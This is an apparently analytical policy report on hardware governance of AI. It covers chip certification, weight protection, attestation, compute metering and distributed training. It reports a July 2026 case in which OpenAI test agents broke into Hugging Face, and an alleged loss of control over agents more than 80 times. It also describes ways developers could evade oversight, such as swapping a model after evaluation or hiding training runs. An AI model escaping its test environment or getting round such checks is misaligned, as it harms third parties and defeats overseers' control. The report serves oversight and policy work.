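Sampling works best against cheating that needs many chips. A state hiding a large training run needs thousands of altered chips, and sampling a few hundred from a cluster of 100,000 would probably find one. A spy stealing model weights may need only a handful. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered chip among 100,000, inspectors would have to destroy 95,000. Protecting weights therefore requires trusted suppliers and secure transport, with sampling as a supplement.

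### Who pays, and who is independent

The maker usually pays for certification at the beginning, but monitoring after the sale costs money for years. Eurosmart (2023), an industry association for digital security, complained that the draft EUCC rules gave certifiers and laboratories extra work without specifying who would pay for it. If the maker pays for each re-examination, it has a reason to avoid having its chips re-examined. Laboratories that depend on a few large chipmakers also have an incentive to please those customers.

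A small fee on every chip sold would be a better way to fund the testing. Destroying 2,995 chips out of a million sold would cost about $90 per chip sold, or 0.3% of the sales price, plus the cost of the laboratory's work. The scheme's owner could collect the fee and assign the laboratory, so that the maker neither chooses the laboratory nor pays it directly.

The European Union's act already has some useful safeguards. An outside body must not design, sell, buy or use the products it assesses, or advise their makers. The pay of its managers and assessors must not depend on how many assessments they do or on the results. Such bodies must also tell one another about negative results, which makes it harder for a rejected maker to find a more lenient body.

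Under the act, an outside body may subcontract work only with the maker's agreement. This protects trade secrets, but if only a few laboratories can take apart an advanced chip, the maker could refuse the one most likely to find a problem. A scheme for accelerators should let the maker object only for a stated reason, such as a laboratory's ties to a competitor, and let someone else decide whether the reason is good.

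The maker also holds the design files that the laboratory needs for its comparison. It could deposit them with the certifier before production starts, along with a hash, so that it can't later change the files to match an altered chip. The laboratory could examine them on machines that the maker controls physically but can't secretly reprogram. Baker and colleagues also suggest using AI agents as auditors, because an agent's memory can be wiped after it has seen confidential material. This could ease the shortage of experts, as long as both sides trust the model and the machine it runs on. None of these arrangements proves that the maker designed the chip honestly, so for high-risk uses two laboratories with different clients should review the original design.

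### Recognition between countries that distrust each other

Mutual recognition means countries accept each other's test results or certificates, so a maker doesn't have to repeat the whole process for every market. The Cyber Resilience Act allows the EU to make mutual recognition agreements with other countries, taking into account their technical development and approach to assessment.

Close allies mainly need to know whether each other's laboratories are competent, which accreditors can check. The United States and China also have to consider that the other's government might tell a laboratory to ignore a backdoor, so neither has much reason to accept the other's certificate. The United States accepts only American laboratories for its export test, and China's list relies on two state centres.

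A product may be kept out of a market even if its test results are accepted there. EU authorities must also consider non-technical factors when they judge how serious a product's security risk is, and member states may restrict suppliers on such grounds. A European ministry could therefore reject a Chinese accelerator that had passed every laboratory test.

Rival states could cooperate without fully recognizing each other's certificates. They could use the same test methods, exchange the raw images and measurements, and let each side choose its own samples and reach its own verdict. This would duplicate work, but neither side would have to trust the other's conclusion. A state could still lie about its images, so technicians from both sides should test the same chip together when results are disputed.

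Another choice is a neutral laboratory. Baker and colleagues note that states may more readily trust a third party not to steal information. They add that a third party may take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. They also mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to interview staff. Laboratories could do the same, though the host government would still control the building.

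### Chips sold before the scheme begins

When any new scheme starts, a large stock of uncertified chips will already exist. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China alone had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025.

Products sold in the EU before December 11, 2027 come under the Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later. Even then, according to Orrick, the Commission's guidance doesn't require the whole product to comply. But the act's duty to report exploited weaknesses already covers older products, so NVIDIA has to report attacks on GPUs it sold in the EU years ago, although the act doesn't require it to repair them.

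A maker has to assess the risks of new units even if the design is old. If it is still selling a 2024 accelerator in 2028, it has to show that the existing protections are good enough. If they are, it doesn't have to redesign the chip.

A certifier could also test old chips and issue a certificate with a narrower claim. For the A100, the certificate might confirm the firmware version and error-correction settings, but not cover whether the owner can extract secrets from the chip. The certifier would need to sample chips in use at data centres, because a spare stored in a warehouse for five years would not show the wear caused by use.

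Operators can make up for functions the old hardware lacks by adding power sensors or network taps, which copy the data passing between machines. Baker and colleagues consider taps between servers more practical than taps between the chips in one server, where the links are much faster and often proprietary. Even at 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it has to record random samples or analyse the data as it passes.

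Regulators can also limit what uncertified chips do. A developer could keep its most valuable weights on certified machines and use uncertified ones for public models. If the world's total computing power doubled every year, chips sold before a scheme began would provide at most an eighth of that total three years later. Those chips could still do as much work as before, so a treaty that limits large training runs would have to count them from the first day.

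## What hardware rules can and cannot do for AI safety

A developer could use certified chips to train a model that helps criminals or ignores its instructions. Model-level safety work aims to prevent this through the model's training, evaluation, filters and monitoring. Hardware rules can support that work by protecting a model's weights from theft, proving that the model in use is the one an evaluator tested, checking a developer's figures for computing power, and restricting people who ignore rules on models.

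### Keeping weights where the safeguards are

A developer's filters and monitoring work only on machines the developer controls. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without them and can also undo its safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, a short extra round of training that needed only ten examples and cost less than $0.20. Preventing theft therefore keeps the other safeguards effective. Developers also want this protection for commercial reasons, so a regulator doesn't have to force it on them.

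Certified chips can protect model weights from theft only if the weights are encrypted everywhere outside those chips and the developer's key server releases the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. The certificate must also cover the whole server, including its resistance to an attacker who can open it. Even then, an employee with permission to export the weights could steal them without attacking a chip. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that stopping theft by determined states may be impossible without government help.

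The benefit is also temporary. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months in October. Stopping a theft may therefore keep a dangerous capability away from criminals for months rather than years. The delay is still useful if software companies use it to fix their products.

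### Proving which model is running

An evaluation applies to one version of a model, and a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and then deploy another. Hardware could expose the switch in three steps:

1. The evaluator tests the model on a machine with confidential computing, which signs a record linking the results to a hash of the weights.
2. When the model is in service, the server's attestation report includes the hash of the weights it has loaded.
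3. A customer or regulator compares the two hashes.

O'Gara and colleagues add that auditors could run such tests without direct access to the weights, which are the developer's most valuable asset.

The H100's report covers firmware and settings, so trusted software on the server has to add the model's hash. It should also add hashes of the filters, the standing instructions and the list of tools the model may use, because a change to any of these can make the same weights behave differently. However, storing the weights in a smaller number format changes the model's hash even if its answers stay almost the same. The evaluator would have to repeat the tests after each change or approve some changes in advance.

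A matching hash is also only as useful as the evaluation. Baker and colleagues point out that, for verification in general, proving a model scores below some limit on a risk test does not show that the limit addresses the danger.

### Checking the EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". Unless the developer successfully contests that presumption, it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

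The unit has to start from the developer's own figures. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 4.4 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common estimate of the work is:

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 400 billion × 4.4 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁵ operations

If the developer reports only 4 trillion tokens, the result is 9.6 × 10²⁴ and the model appears to be below the threshold.

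Billing records might not show whether the developer passed 10²⁵ operations. They could show that it used 10,000 H100s for 31 days, but not how fast the chips ran. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would have done 1.06 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 36%, about 9.5 × 10²⁴. A meter in the chips would count the operations directly. If the true total were 1.06 × 10²⁵, a meter that missed 5% of them would still record just over 10²⁵.

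The meter has to be tamper-resistant, and the regulator has to know that the developer used no other chips. The law must also define which operations count. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe a developer that trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold and never releases it, then distills it by using its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. A meter could reveal the teacher's training, but whether that matters depends on the law. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases. If so, a meter would be most useful for these models, because outsiders have no product to examine.

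### Reaching actors who ignore the rules

Some developers will refuse evaluations and some states will not sign agreements, but they may still need chips that other countries control. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. In 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so a rule can target them without affecting most other electronics.

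Cutting off an actor's chip supply can enforce a rule only if the actor needs a large number of chips and can't get them elsewhere, and if someone notices the violation and is willing to act. These conditions may hold for a company that wants to train one of the world's most capable models, but not for a criminal who wants to run a downloaded model, since one graphics card may be enough for that.

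### The same arithmetic for help and harm

A model may search a web server for weaknesses because the server's owner wants to repair them or because a thief wants to get in. The chip multiplies the same kinds of matrices in both cases, and even the instructions to the model may be identical. Power measurements can distinguish training from inference, but they don't show who owns the web server or what the user will do with the answer.

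A chip could run a second model that checks the conversation for signs of misuse, then sign a record that the check took place. The record would prove that the developer had not switched off this filter, but it would have to keep the conversation private. Model-level testing would still be needed to measure how often the filter is right.

### Would a chip certificate have prevented the Hugging Face break-in?

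In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The analysis here is an inference from what each kind of certificate covers, not an investigator's finding.

| Certificate | What it would have confirmed | Likely effect on the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Correct computation | The chips return the right results | None |
| Functional safety | A hardware fault does not lead to danger | None |
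| Security | Outsiders can't steal weights or alter firmware | None on the agents; perhaps less damage at Hugging Face |
| Functions that verify or limit use | Where the chips are and how much they compute | None, but better evidence afterwards |

Agents running on chips that work perfectly can still break into a website, so tests for hardware faults would not prevent it, just as they would not prevent a car's model from misjudging a road. A root of trust would have let the agents start because they were authorised software on authorised machines. Confidential computing could have made them harder to supervise, because OpenAI would have needed a monitor inside the protected environment.

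At Hugging Face, memory isolation might have protected some data from intruders who had taken over a host computer, but it would not have stopped intruders with a valid password.

A location check would have shown the chips in the right place, and a meter would have recorded an ordinary amount of work. An off-switch could have stopped the agents, but only after someone noticed what they were doing, and OpenAI could presumably stop its own machines already.

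Attestation might have helped if OpenAI had encrypted the weights of the model under test and released the key only to servers with an approved network gateway, a device that blocks connections to the outside. The test would not have started if the gateway had been missing or misconfigured. But the agents would still have got out if they had found a flaw in an approved gateway. The certificate would therefore have to cover the whole test environment, and the gateway would matter more than the accelerator.

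Signed records could also have helped investigators. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI officials said the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A chip's signed record of which model and code it ran would be hard to alter later, but the law would have to require companies to keep such records and hand them over. Preventing another break-in depends more on isolating test networks, monitoring agents, and training models to stay within their instructions.

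### More capability from less computing

Hardware rules also become less effective over time as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that developers could reach the same performance with half the compute after about 8.4 months. The estimate is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a higher estimate for recent models, about a sixfold efficiency gain each year.

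The EU threshold dates from 2023. If these rates applied to a model that needed 10²⁵ operations then, an equally capable model three years later would need:

| Rate of progress | Gain per year | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14.3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Halving every 8.4 months | 2.7-fold | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| Sixfold gain each year | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² |
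| Halving every 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | 3.9 × 10²² |

At the middle estimate of 8.4 months, 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak could do the work in about 20 days. The US remote-access rule begins to require a licence at roughly that number of chips.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that small developers gain this much. Earlier research had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed recent improvements from small models one at a time, and concluded that the total gain for developers with little computing power was less than 100-fold. The biggest advance, the switch to transformers, helps more as models grow. An older design needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times as much to reach a better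 one.

If this pattern holds, controlling chips remains more effective than the headline figures suggest, because developers with few chips can't fully exploit the new methods. The evidence comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations. Small developers can also get around this limit by fine-tuning a large model that someone else has published, which Ansari reports typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

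Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. This does not increase the compute used in training, so a threshold based on training compute misses it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising it to 10²⁶. That would let a small evaluation unit concentrate on the largest models, but it would leave out more of the efficient ones. Metering compute cannot resolve this conflict, so regulators need a second criterion based on what models can do.

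### Training across many sites

Large data centres are attractive to regulators because they are easy to detect and few companies own them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways this could change. A large company may split one training run between distant sites, or volunteers may train a model together over the internet with nobody in overall control.

Volunteers have already trained fairly large models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Participants could join or leave at any time, and they exchanged updates only occasionally, compressing them more than 146-fold. By the formula above, the training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, or about 5% of the EU threshold.

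Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest finished models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional ones. But the compute used for internet training was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest developers. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. Training also becomes less efficient as more sites take part. With 10,000 sites, it might take six times as many operations to get the same result.

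Training over the internet could pass a fixed threshold much sooner. The network behind Covenant-72B was performing 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second in December 2025. At that speed, it would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 129 days.

Spreading a training run across many sites defeats some hardware rules but not others. A power meter at one data centre measures only a fraction of the run, and a cloud provider may see only a small customer. Ansari cites a RAND model in which a developer hides a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations by dividing it into 58 smaller ones. A meter inside each chip would still count every operation, and Covenant-72B's participants used NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre chip that could contain such a meter. But someone would have to combine the totals from many owners in many countries, including owners with no legal duty to report.

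### Consumer chips, old chips and rival chips

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. A regulator could put meters in gaming cards too, but it would then be monitoring millions of private computers to find a few criminals.

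Rules on training have to account for old chips that lack meters. According to Epoch AI, the world had computing power equal to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the largest data centres each held less than 2% of it. Someone who owned 1% of that computing power could do 10²⁵ operations in less than two days, if they could link the chips well and run them at 40% of their peak.

New chips may also come from makers outside the scheme. According to figures from 2025 cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance is in the United States and 15% is in China. Most of China's share may still depend on foreign chips, but China has its own chip designers and factories. Ansari cites one expert who considers China generations behind in important production equipment and another who finds that some Chinese chips are approaching recent Western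 designs.

Strict rules could narrow the gap. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which excessive export controls speed up innovation in the rival country. Unwelcome functions in American chips might have a similar effect, because a Chinese maker could advertise chips without them. A treaty would require both countries to include the functions or accept sensors outside the chips, because a scheme that covers only American designs can't verify what China does with its own chips.

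### Hardware as the layer other rules need

Supporters of hardware governance argue that rules on models can't be enforced without it. A developer can copy a model in minutes, hide a dataset and misreport a test, but can't train a leading model without a large number of chips. O'Gara and colleagues add that if two countries agree to test their models before release and neither can check on the other, each has a reason to cheat first. Reliable evidence from chips could remove the fear that the other side is cheating. A government that could monitor how buyers used chips might also be able to relax export controls and permit sales to countries it does not fully trust.

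*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes moving control to the chips, because anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. It also proposes limiting how much work the chips may do without attestation.

The proposal cites evidence that ten examples are enough to undo the safeguards. If so, only an extremely low limit would prevent this, and such a limit would block a great deal of ordinary research and business. Ansari cites the same warning from Puri about using compute thresholds to stop attacks with small models. Hardware could plausibly support rules on very large training runs, but it can't support rules on every use of a model. Much of what a treaty would need still requires research and development.

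Domestic regulators can demand documents, question staff and test models now, without waiting for new chip functions, and a false statement can lead to a fine. O'Gara and colleagues argue convincingly that engineers have to start work on these functions before governments know whether they will need them, because new functions take years to reach production. That justifies paying for prototypes and tests, but not yet requiring the functions in every chip.

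### Hardware control as a distraction or a danger

Mueller, whom Ansari cites, calls AI compute "just distributed computing". On this view, controlling AI through hardware would require controlling all networked computers, which is unrealistic at best. The Hugging Face case supports a related complaint about spending priorities. If no chip certificate would have stopped the agents, the money for tamper-proof enclosures might do more good if spent on evaluation and monitoring.

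Others fear that effective controls would give governments too much power. A government that can refuse a computing licence to a dangerous laboratory can also refuse one to a newspaper or an opposition party. Ansari cites warnings from Sastry and colleagues that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse tools such as chip registers. Countries without their own chips would have little say in the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a survey that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered GPUs.

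Supporters can answer Mueller by limiting the scope of the rules. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves out almost everyone who owns a computer. They also want several parties to approve any enforcement action. The complaint about priorities is weaker against weight protection and tests for wrong results, which benefit developers whether or not a government regulates them. It is much stronger against off-switches, which are expensive, unproven and useful mainly if a treaty comes into force.

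The narrow scope may not last, however. As training becomes more efficient, regulators who want to control the same capabilities will have to monitor smaller and smaller projects. A rule that affects a dozen companies today could reach universities and small businesses within a few years, which would increase the threat to liberty. A hardware law should therefore set a minimum project size that officials can't lower without a new vote in the legislature. Such a law will miss some dangerous models, and governments will have to deal with those through rules on models and their use.

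### Hardware as one layer among several

Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe for verifying an agreement rely on people instead of hardware: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so states could start them long before certified meters exist.

One reason to combine several approaches is that each can catch violations the others miss. If three independent checks each miss 30% of violations, only 2.7% (0.3³) escape all three. A weakness in a chip's attestation would matter less, because an employee might report a hidden project or a power sensor might detect it.

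But the checks may not be independent. A state that breaks an agreement may control the chip factory, the data centre and the police who can punish a whistleblower, so one decision could weaken all three checks at once. If each check depends on the state's cooperation and the state withdraws it, the combined miss rate could approach 100%. Several weak checks can also create false confidence, because each inspector may assume that another will catch what they miss. Agreements should therefore include at least one check that the inspected state doesn't control, such as foreign intelligence, and inspectors should test the whole system by staging violations.

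With that condition, this is the most convincing of the three positions, because it doesn't require a chip to recognise a harmful purpose or a model evaluator to find a secret data centre. Regulators can also use it to set priorities by asking which missing evidence a hardware function would supply and whether a cheaper source exists. An audit with access to the original logs may be enough to check a domestic developer's training total, but checking a rival state's may require a sensor or meter that both sides have tested.
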